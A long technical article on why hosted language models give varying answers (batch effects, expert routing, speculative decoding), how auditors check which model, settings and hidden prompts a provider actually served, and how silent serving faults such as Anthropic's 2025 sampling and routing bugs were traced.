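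Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed in how they named Feynman's birthplace. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all thousand responses were identical.

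The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so an engineer who had stored one of these answers and ran the prompt once more under similar traffic would have had at most an 8% chance of getting it back, even with the same model, prompt and settings.

Models that write long reasoning have more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model varied with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems, compared with 1.71 points for a model of the same size that doesn't write long reasoning. On a larger set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point in bf16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Running fully in FP32 roughly doubles the memory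 and time. The researchers suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to FP32 just before each multiplication, which kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

Changes in traffic alone can alter much of a model's wording but few of its final answers. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to SGLang eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. Qwen3-30B's text changed on 790 problems, but its final answer on only 33. Its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so someone looking only at the score would have missed these changes.

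The best evidence suggests that batching seldom determines whether a model gives an unsafe answer. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether three small models would refuse harmful requests in one batch and comply in another. An automatic scorer flagged 63 possible changes, but manual review confirmed only 17, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Across a wider set of 15 models, changes from complying to refusing were about twice as common as the reverse. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the flagged cases from the first test, 22 changed again with standard vLLM and none did with its batch-invariant mode. An engineer with one unsafe answer can't rule out the batch as the cause, but shouldn't start by assuming it.

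### Experts and drafted tokens

Many large models, including Qwen3-235B, are *mixtures of experts*. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few it scores highest. When two experts are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the token then passes through different weights. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that routers are sensitive to small, meaningless changes in their input.

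Karvonen and colleagues also point out that some systems limit how many tokens an expert accepts in one step, so another user's tokens could fill an expert and change where this user's tokens go. Cankaya found no such effect in experiments that included several mixture-of-experts models. The effect probably depends on whether a server uses these limits. Xin and colleagues found that the text changed on more problems with Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, than with Llama-3.1-70B, which is not one (790 versus 484), but the models differ in too many other ways for this to show that routing was the cause.

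Speculative decoding can also change outputs. Its rule for accepting drafted tokens preserves the model's probabilities only in exact arithmetic, and a GPU may add numbers in a different order when it checks five positions at once than when it computes one. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) compared the two methods using greedy decoding on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. After 128 tokens, 90 of 150 answers differed. Running the prompts in batches of four changed 104 of the 150. Rerunning 60 of the prompts one token at a time, as in the original run, reproduced all 60 answers.

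Khan and R also measured the gap between the top two tokens' logits wherever two answers first diverged. It was never more than 0.375, and about 11% of all positions had gaps that small. On average, a 100-token answer from this model would have about eleven positions where rounding could plausibly change which token is chosen.

In *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026) tested a supposedly lossless method on 1,190 prompts. It produced exactly the same text as ordinary decoding for only 45% of them. Some mismatches come from bugs rather than rounding. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) traced corrupted outputs in some systems to an error in how they tracked the token positions of requests in a batch.

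### Servers that can repeat an answer

The direct remedy is to make every kernel add numbers in a fixed order. For matrix multiplication, the server can use one kernel configuration for all batch sizes. For attention, it can split the earlier tokens into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. Given 1,000 earlier tokens and four cores, a standard kernel might use four pieces of 250. A batch-invariant kernel could use three pieces of 256 and one of 232, and it would split the tokens at the same places no matter how many cores were free.

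vLLM and SGLang both offer such a mode, off by default. Fixed orders are slower because they give up the shortcuts that suit each batch size. In He's test, vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests in its normal mode, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after He improved the attention kernel. Later measurements vary widely:

| Measured by | What they ran | Cost compared with normal mode |
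|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch-invariant vLLM, 8-billion-parameter model | 62% more time |
| LMSYS | SGLang's first deterministic release, 8-billion-parameter model | 34% more time on average |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang's deterministic mode, 30- and 70-billion-parameter models on four GPUs | 1.6 to 6.3 times the time per output token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM's batch-invariant mode, same models | 2.8 to 10.3 times |
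| Xin and colleagues | Detent, same models | 1.01 to 1.22 times |

The worst figures come from servers so overloaded that their queues kept growing. Detent, the researchers' own system, is faster because it keeps many of the fast kernels. The researchers noticed that many of these kernels are batch-invariant by themselves, and that the batch affects the result only when the server chooses among them by batch size. Detent fixes those choices in advance for a given kind of traffic. If the operator later retunes it, the same request may give a different answer.

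*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a system from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, runs ordinary requests at full speed. For requests that need repeatable answers, the server generates tokens with the fast kernels, then recomputes them in passes of a fixed size, which always add numbers in the same order. If it has generated three tokens and the first matches the recomputed one but the second doesn't, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the recomputed token, discards the third and continues from there. It also overwrites the cached keys and values with the recomputed ones, since the old ones could affect later tokens. When one request in eleven needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch from 931 tokens per second to 415, while LLM-42 ran at 911. Xin and colleagues later compared LLM-42 with Detent on newer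 software and found LLM-42 slower than Detent even when only 2% of requests needed repeatable answers.

Some developers build in batch invariance from the start. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote batch-invariant kernels for that model with negligible decoding overhead. This suggests that the high overheads in the table are due more to insufficiently optimized kernels than to any hard limit.

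The guarantees have limits. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the mode as a beta feature and lists the hardware and models on which developers have tested it. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the vLLM contributor monishver11, found that speculative and ordinary decoding sometimes gave different answers on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs even with the mode switched on. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists one attention library that can't reuse cached prompts in SGLang's deterministic mode. In general, an operator who changes the GPU model or the software version should expect different numerical results.

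For someone investigating a complaint, the larger difficulty is that the mode has to be on when the user asks the question. If the operator switches it on afterwards, every replay will give the same answer, but that answer may not be the one the user saw. LLM-42's option to mark individual requests works well for planned tests and audits, but nobody knows in advance which customer's question will lead to a complaint.

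Cankaya proposes recording the conditions of a run instead of holding them constant. An exact replay in that study required the GPU model, the exact weights, the way the model was split across GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at every step. The first four rarely change while a server is running, and the batch size is one whole number per step. If a step mixes prefill and decoding, the record must also include the length and stage of each request in that step. vLLM's optional per-step log comes close to this but lacks the individual lengths. With random sampling, the engineer would also need the seed.

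### What a failed replay shows

When a replay gives a different answer, some condition differed between the two runs. It could have been the random draw, the batch, the cache or the hardware, or something more serious, such as different weights or a system prompt missing from the record. If a user reports that the model named Sydney as Australia's capital and the replay gives "Canberra", the engineer can't conclude that the user misreported the answer, that someone has since fixed the model, or that "Sydney" won't come up again.

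When two answers to the same request differ, the first token that differs is more useful for finding the cause than the amount of text that differs. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed word can make the rest of the answer completely different. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load. In most of the answers they show, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it.

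An engineer who has the recorded token IDs can learn more by not letting the model write freely. Karvonen and colleagues feed the prompt and the recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass. At each position they compare the token the copy would have chosen with the token in the record, using the same seed and therefore the same noise:

δ = maxᵢ (zᵢ + T · gᵢ) − (zᵣ + T · gᵣ)

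Here r is the recorded token. The difference δ is zero if the copy would have made the same choice. At temperature zero the noise drops out and δ is the gap between two logits. In the near-tie above, with 10.02 for "Canberra" and 9.98 for "Sydney", δ would be 0.04, which rounding could easily explain. If δ were 4, the copy would give "Canberra" about 55 times the probability of "Sydney". Rounding would then be a very unlikely explanation, so the engineer should look for different weights, a different prompt or a fault in sampling, like the one at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen.

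In the researchers' tests, over 98% of tokens matched when the seed was shared. From 300 tokens of output, they could distinguish a model with weights compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When they allowed for differences between two types of GPU, they had trouble distinguishing a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on Qwen3-30B.

A copy used to replay a request should match the original server as closely as possible. Cankaya found that weight format and numerical precision caused the largest differences, followed by the attention software and the GPU model, while batch size caused some of the smallest. An engineer who replays a bf16 model's request on a laptop, using a compressed version of the model, may therefore introduce a larger difference than the one they are investigating.

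If the original request used random sampling and nobody kept the seed, the engineer can still use a copy of the model to calculate how likely each recorded token was. A single unlikely token is weak evidence of a difference, because a token with a probability of 2% should turn up about once in fifty draws. A long run of tokens to which the copy assigns low probability is much better evidence that the original server was running something else.

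## Which model, settings and hidden text produced the answer

The application's record of the "Sydney" answer probably includes a model name, but the name doesn't reliably identify the weights, settings or prompt that the engineer needs to reproduce or explain the answer. Whoever runs the server chooses the name and can change what runs under it.

### What a model name leaves open

In vLLM, the operator can choose any name for the server to report. According to vLLM's documentation, a server can accept several names and puts the first in every response and in its metrics. If an operator lists "support-bot" and "mistral-7b", in that order, the response to a request for "mistral-7b" is labelled "support-bot". If the operator sets no name, vLLM reports the name or path of the model it loaded. That is more useful but still incomplete, because separate options control the revision of the weights,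 their compression, the chat template and the default sampling settings. An operator who doesn't specify a revision gets the default one, so restarting the server with the same command can load newer weights under the old name.

Hosted services have a similar problem with *aliases*, general names that a provider can point to a new version at any time. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* gives "gpt-4" as an example of a requested name and "gpt-4-0613" as the name of the model that answered. An application that stores only "gpt-4" has no record of when the provider moved the alias. The name in the response is meant to be exact, but a tracing tool can only copy what the provider returns. In the example on OpenAI's *Create chat completion* API reference page, the request and the response both contain "gpt-6-astra", so the returned name gives no more information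 than the requested one.

Many applications reach a model through a gateway, which passes each request to one of several hosts. Some services also choose among models, for instance by sending easy questions to a cheaper one or moving traffic from a busy model to an idle variant. Routing can also go wrong, as in 2025, when Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers.

Hosts of the same open model can run it differently. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 endpoints that offered Qwen3.8-27B through OpenRouter, a large gateway. Ten advertised 8-bit weights, three 4-bit and two 16-bit, and six didn't state a precision. The researchers also sent 20 prompts at temperatures of 0 and 1 to these endpoints and to 15 that offered a Gemma model. Six of the 36 appeared to ignore the temperature setting.

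The developer's own service may not run the model in a plain configuration either. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that the endpoint run by Qwen's developer applied a *presence penalty*, subtracting about 1.5 from the logit of any token already in the text. At temperature 1, this divides the token's odds relative to an unused token by about 4.5. A customer who ran the same weights without the penalty would get noticeably different text.

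Such differences can affect whether an application works. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests by Kimi K2's developer in which the model's tool calling on some hosts was only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version's.

### Identifiers in the response

OpenAI's reference page, as it stood in November 2026, lists several fields that an application can store with an answer:

| Field | Documented meaning | What it leaves open |
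|---|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier for the response | Everything about the model, unless OpenAI looks up its own records |
| created | The time, in whole seconds | Which version was running at that time |
| model | The model that OpenAI used | The precision, server software and hidden prompt |
| service_tier | The type of processing OpenAI actually used, if the request set this option | Whether different tiers run the same configuration |
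| usage | Counts of input, output, cached and reasoning tokens | The tokens themselves |
| system_fingerprint | The backend configuration (deprecated) | What the configuration contains |

These are the provider's own statements, and an outsider can't verify them. The most useful one for tracing is the system fingerprint, which OpenAI introduced for use with the seed. A developer could send the same seed and settings twice and expect mostly the same answer, and a new fingerprint would indicate that the backend had changed. OpenAI now marks both the fingerprint and the seed as deprecated, so developers shouldn't build on them, and the sample response on the page has no fingerprint.

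The fingerprint field was unreliable even when OpenAI supported it. In *No system fingerprints for GPT-4-0613*, a forum post from February 2024, a user set a seed and a temperature of zero and got an empty fingerprint from one model but not from two others. Tools that follow OpenTelemetry's conventions should still store the fingerprint when there is one. Other providers may still return it. Apidog's *Fingerprint*, an undated third-party copy of xAI's documentation, describes one in every response.

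As with vLLM's fingerprint, an engineer who sees the fingerprint change would have to ask the provider why. If the answers "Canberra" on Monday and "Sydney" on Tuesday came with the same fingerprint, she could rule out a backend change, provided the fingerprint covers everything relevant. OpenAI's page doesn't say whether it covers hidden prompts.

### Text the application never sees

An application can log every message it sends and still not have the whole prompt. A provider can put its own system prompt ahead of the application's, or insert further instructions later in the conversation.

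The best-known example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which answers posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change got around the company's review process.

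If xAI's account is right, the cause was text in the prompt that no user could see. Someone who had the user's post, the model's name and even the weights could have replayed the request and got an ordinary reply. A dated history of the prompt would have shown the cause within minutes, but only xAI had one.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised stricter checks on changes and a team to watch for problems around the clock. Publication gives investigators a text to compare with the bot's behaviour, though they still have to trust that the server uses the published version.

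Outsiders also couldn't tell what else the change had affected. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified prompt reached Grok's users on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

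The model's reasoning may also be missing from the logs. Some providers return only a summary of it, or an encrypted copy that the application can send back with the next message but can't read. In OpenAI's sample response, the usage field gives a count of reasoning tokens, but the message contains none of the reasoning. If a model generates 1,200 tokens of reasoning and a 40-token answer, an application that receives only the answer can save about 3% of the model's output. The missing reasoning matters for tracing because it is part of the model's input for each word of the answer. If it included "the largest city is Sydney", the probability of "Sydney" in the answer could be far higher than with the visible prompt alone.

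Nobody can recover the original reasoning tokens from a summary, and even the full reasoning might not explain the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses reasoning summaries as the only evidence for checking which model ran. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit how much reasoning effort a provider applies.

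### Comparing samples of answers

If the provider's identifiers aren't enough, an auditor can try to infer the model from its answers. The simplest method is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked four open models such questions 500 times each. The models could often name their family or developer, but they gave correct technical details, such as their size or compression, less than 5% of the time. Even the family names were correct much less often when a system prompt said the models were Meta's LLaMA.

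Statistical tests ignore what a model claims to be and compare many of its answers with many from a reference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the test that most later work compares itself with. It estimates a distance between two distributions of answers, called the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the reference model to the same prompt, z and z′ are two from the service under test, and E is the average over many such pairs. The function k counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If the service runs the reference model, answers match as often across the two groups as within them, and the distance is zero.

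Suppose the reference model, asked for Australia's capital in one word, returns "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10%, while the service returns "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two service answers with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.66. The distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. The auditor then estimates how often samples from a single model would give a distance that large by chance.

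Gao and colleagues tried this on 50-token continuations of 25 Wikipedia snippets, with an average of ten continuations per snippet. They compared five models with their compressed and watermarked versions. The median *power*, the share of trials in which the test detected a real difference, was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only difference was between 32-bit and 16-bit weights.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the distance between one of its models and the reference was 0.03, about the same as between that Llama model and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the paper's samples, Perplexity's three continuations of one snippet all named the same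 publisher and year, while the reference model's varied. This suggests that Perplexity's service was less random than the reference, which could come from a sampling setting as easily as from different weights. The test can't identify the cause of the differences it detects.

Cai and colleagues then looked at how a dishonest host might avoid detection, and the older detection methods did badly. Text classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version of a model distinguished original models from 8-bit ones about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Benchmark scores barely changed either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% in 8 bits, and the 8-bit version did better on a set of hard science questions.

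On smaller models, the two-sample test detected the compressed version less than 20% of the time, even when it produced every answer. Gao and colleagues' results would suggest a higher rate. The test worked on larger models until the host mixed answers from the compressed and genuine models. When 20% of answers came from the compressed version, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the test's false-alarm rate. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

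### Tracking log probabilities

A sampled token is a single outcome, while its log probabilities describe the odds from which the server drew it. An auditor who has them can work with far fewer responses. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and store the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate because of numerical noise, so the researchers average them over several requests and compare two periods:

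S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens. If one token's average moved from −0.41 to −0.36 and another's from −1.41 to −1.61, S would be (0.05 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.125. To check whether that could be noise, the auditor pools the responses from both periods, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split gives an S at least as large.

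The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. Using ten responses from the unaltered model and ten from the altered one, they measured how well each method told the two apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of algebra questions 0.878 and the two-sample test 0.670. Tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. None of the methods detected LoRA fine-tuning well, because it changes the weights much less. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year with tracking and $146 with the two-sample test.

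They then queried 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the weights to stay the same. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The 37 changes are therefore unconfirmed, but most are probably real, because the researchers set the threshold at 12 or more standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation.

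The dates are the main benefit for an engineer investigating a complaint. If an hourly record shows a jump between the last good answer and the first bad one, the engineer has good reason to ask the provider what it did that day. The method doesn't distinguish new weights from a new GPU, and it depends on access that providers can withdraw. Only 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded, or 23%, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token check impossible there. A check of a company's API may also miss a change that affects only its consumer product, such as a new prompt for a bot on X.

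### Detecting a substitute in part of the traffic

The tests of 2026 concentrate on the case that defeated the earlier ones, in which a host sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Mei and colleagues also wanted a test that would not accuse honest hosts of fraud because they used an unusual temperature or penalty. They run each answer through their own copy of the advertised model and calculate how surprising it is:

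z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

The surprise sₜ of a token is minus its log probability, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that surprise when the token is sampled from the model. In the earlier example with three opening words at temperature 1, the mean surprise is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.65. "Hello", the least likely word, has a surprise of 2.41, so the one-word reply "Hello" would have a z of 2.4. Two such choices in a row would give a z of 3.4.

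An unusual temperature shifts all the answers' scores together, whereas a substitute model gives a few answers very odd scores. The researchers therefore choose the temperature that centres the batch's scores on zero, then count the answers that still score above 3. They decide how many such answers to allow by running the advertised model in 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

Each audit used 200 requests and cost under 16 cents in API charges. The false alarm rate was at or below 6.9% for all 26 ordinary endpoints in the study. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, given the same allowance for ordinary variation, never detected the main substitutes they were tried on.

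The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When another host supplied it and answers were limited to 30 tokens, the test detected it only 33% of the time. In that setting, the test needed at least eight of 200 answers to look odd, and with 10% substitution only about 20 came from the older model. When the answers came from the developer's own platform, with default settings and up to 400 tokens, the test detected the older release at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them going to the older model.

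Hidden prompts produced the opposite error. One host documented that it added its own system prompt to Qwen3.8-27B, and the test flagged this deployment in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. An auditor who hadn't read the documentation could easily conclude that the host had swapped the model.

The choice of test prompt also affects whether an auditor can detect a substituted model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examined a very small Qwen model whose host secretly sends a share ε of requests to a 4-bit version. If each 4-bit answer has a recognisable sign with probability q, an auditor needs about ln(1/δ) / (εq) requests to limit the chance of missing every sign to δ. With a prompt that allowed many different answers, q was 0.42, so the auditor would need about 72 requests if ε is 10% and δ is 5%. With a more predictable prompt, q was only 0.06, barely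 above the false-alarm rate of 0.05, and the method failed. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests services that resell access to 16 models and also tries to estimate the share of requests a reseller diverts.

All these methods use a sample of traffic to assess a service. Even if a test correctly found that the cheaper model had answered 10% of requests, the engineer would know only that, before any other evidence, there was a one-in-ten chance that it wrote "Sydney". A test run today also wouldn't show what the host was doing last week.

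### Checking a recorded answer against a trusted copy

To check a past answer, a verifier can run the answer's recorded tokens through a trusted copy of the model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a small extra record that the provider keeps for this purpose. After every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the model's last hidden state and selects the 128 largest values, ignoring their signs, because rounding differences disturb large values less than small ones. The provider then encodes the values and their positions as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, whereas storing the hidden states of all 32 tokens for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take 262 kilobytes.

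The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through the trusted copy in one pass, which is much faster than generating the answer token by token. It then compares the largest values. For a bf16 model, the answer passes if no more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size, and the remaining digits of the others are close on average. In the researchers' tests on three models, this check detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model partly on computers it didn't control, used the method to check those computers' work. Its verifiers could be up to 100 times faster than the machines they were checking, and could save more time by checking only a random selection of the work.

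Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold, meant to work for all models, misses smaller changes such as some forms of weight compression. They also raise a more basic objection, that a host could write the answer with a cheap model, then run the finished text once through the right model and record genuine hidden states for it. The record would pass, because it proves only that the right model processed the text.

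DiFR, described in the previous section, closes this gap by repeating the random draw for each recorded token. The provider doesn't have to store anything from inside the model. Anyone can already use a version of this on an open model by sending requests at temperature zero, where no seed is necessary, and checking the replies. Another version of DiFR uses compressed hidden states. It detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from only two tokens, but it can't check the sampling.

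*Zero-knowledge proofs*, a stronger cryptographic tool, let a provider prove that it ran a computation correctly without disclosing the weights, but they are still far too slow for this use. Ong and colleagues calculate from one system's published speed that a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days. *IMMACULATE* (2026) aims for an audit that takes less computation and also keeps the weights secret. It assumes that a cheating provider alters at least 10% of its answers. At that rate, 30 randomly chosen answers would include an altered one about 96% of the time, but a sample of that size would usually miss the cheating if the provider altered only one answer in a thousand.

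Secure hardware is more practical. Some recent GPUs can run a model in a protected area and sign a statement of which code and weights they loaded. Customers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an 8-billion-parameter model with 64 simultaneous requests. Total output fell by less than 3%, and the first token took 16% longer to arrive.

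The checks differ most in what they require from each side:

| Check | From the provider | From the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Text | About 250 answers, and as many from a reference |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | Earlier responses from the same endpoint |
| API-TAIL | Text | The model's weights and about 200 answers |
| TOPLOC | A record of hidden-state values, made during the request | The weights, the full prompt and the answer's token IDs |
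| DiFR | The seed, sampling method and exact configuration | The weights, the full prompt and the answer's token IDs |
| Secure hardware | A signed statement from the processor | The expected code and weights, or hashes of them |

A customer of a closed model has no weights to run, so only the provider, or an auditor it trusts with the weights, could use TOPLOC or DiFR on the answer. Even with an open model, it can be hard to supply the full prompt, because the verifier has to give the trusted copy everything that the original model read, including any hidden reasoning. If the host added a system prompt that the verifier doesn't know about, the check can fail even though the host ran the right weights, and the verifier couldn't tell from the failure whether the weights or the prompt differed.

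## Faults that change answers without raising an error

Even when a host runs the right model with the right prompt, a fault in its software or hardware can make the answers bad. If the fault also makes requests fail, engineers usually notice at once. On 27 November 2026, Anthropic saw an unusual number of errors on requests to its model Claude Fable 5.2. The first entry in Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) is timed 10:34 UTC, and the company had deployed a fix by 10:40. In 2025 and earlier in 2026, Anthropic had to trace six problems that made answers worse without causing errors, and it took between four days and nearly five weeks to deploy the first fix for each.

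Users also notice gibberish quickly. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to answer with nonsensical sequences of words. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug that made kernels compute incorrect results on certain GPU configurations, so the model produced slightly wrong token numbers. Those numbers still stood for real pieces of text, so the server could return the text as an ordinary successful reply. Users posted screenshots, and Gizmodo reported that OpenAI posted its first notice at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time and the all-clear at 11:14 the next morning.

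### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

It is much harder to find a fault that affects a few requests and leaves most answers readable. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three such faults, which overlapped. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and sells access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, so a fault can affect customers of one service without affecting those of another.

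The earliest fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent some ordinary, shorter Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of the model that could read a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below one request in 250,000.

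The routing was also "sticky": a user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first. This changes what people report. Suppose everyone sends 50 messages and 0.8% of them are misrouted. If the server were chosen afresh for each message, about a third of users would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would ignore it. With perfectly sticky routing, one user in 125 would get 50 bad answers and the rest would get none. That user would be certain that the model had got worse, and everyone else would disagree.

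Anthropic deployed corrected routing on 4 September and finished the rollout to its own services and Vertex AI on 16 September. Traces that named the server would have helped find the fault only if someone had thought to compare each request's length with the type of server that handled it.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a misconfiguration on the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some got obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back. Willison (2025) mentioned an earlier notice of a fault that had affected the two Opus models for 56.5 hours, which fits these dates.

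Stored log probabilities might have misled an engineer here. If the server computed them after the corruption, the stray character would have had a high probability and looked like a confident choice. Searching for Thai letters in answers to English questions would have worked better. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### How the likeliest token disappeared

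The remaining fault was in the step that picks the most likely tokens before the random draw. Anthropic typically uses top-p with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, which removes only very unlikely tokens. The server has to sort the probabilities to apply this threshold. A large Claude model runs on tens of chips or more, each holding some of the probabilities, so an exact sort requires coordinating data between chips. Anthropic therefore used an approximate top-k routine, which finds the most likely tokens quickly but may make mistakes among the least likely. Those mistakes hardly matter, because the server would almost never draw such tokens.

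In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, when they should always have returned it. The engineers added a workaround for that case and later traced the problem to numerical precision. The model computes probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the TPU's vector processor works in 32 bits. By default, XLA, the compiler that translates the code into TPU instructions, may convert some operations to 32 bits for speed.

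A simplified case shows how a mismatch between the two formats can drop the most likely token. In the earlier example of a reply's first word, "I" had a probability of 0.6652, which rounds to 0.6641 in bf16. Suppose one operation finds that the highest probability is 0.6652, and another then searches the rounded probabilities for a token with at least that probability. It finds none, so "I" is dropped.

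On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that fixed this mismatch. The engineers believed they had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding another bug. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the approximate top-k routine returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most likely token. Once the workaround was gone, these errors affected users' answers.

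If the routine drops "I" from the three-word example, the server rescales the remaining probabilities, and the reply opens with "Great" 73% of the time and "Hello" 27%. Either opening is fine, but the damage is greater where only one token is right. A model might give "Canberra" a probability of 95%, "Sydney" 4% and "Melbourne" 1%. If "Canberra" is dropped, the reply names Sydney four times in five. The server logs a success even though the sampler discarded the right answer the model had computed.

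The bug's behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after the top-k step and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but the way compilers work suggests a reason. The compiler, XLA, merges neighbouring operations and chooses number formats and memory layouts for the whole group. A debugging tool that reads an intermediate value forces the compiler to keep that value, which can split the group and produce a different program. The engineer may then be inspecting a program that doesn't have the fault. Batch size mattered too, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

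The engineers eventually wrote a short program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU, and sent it to the XLA team. Anthropic had already rolled the change back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. User reports then led it to do the same for Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too. During the investigation, the engineers found that exact top-k was no longer much slower than the approximate version and switched to it.

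### Why tests and complaints didn't isolate the causes

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month because the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Its benchmarks didn't show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

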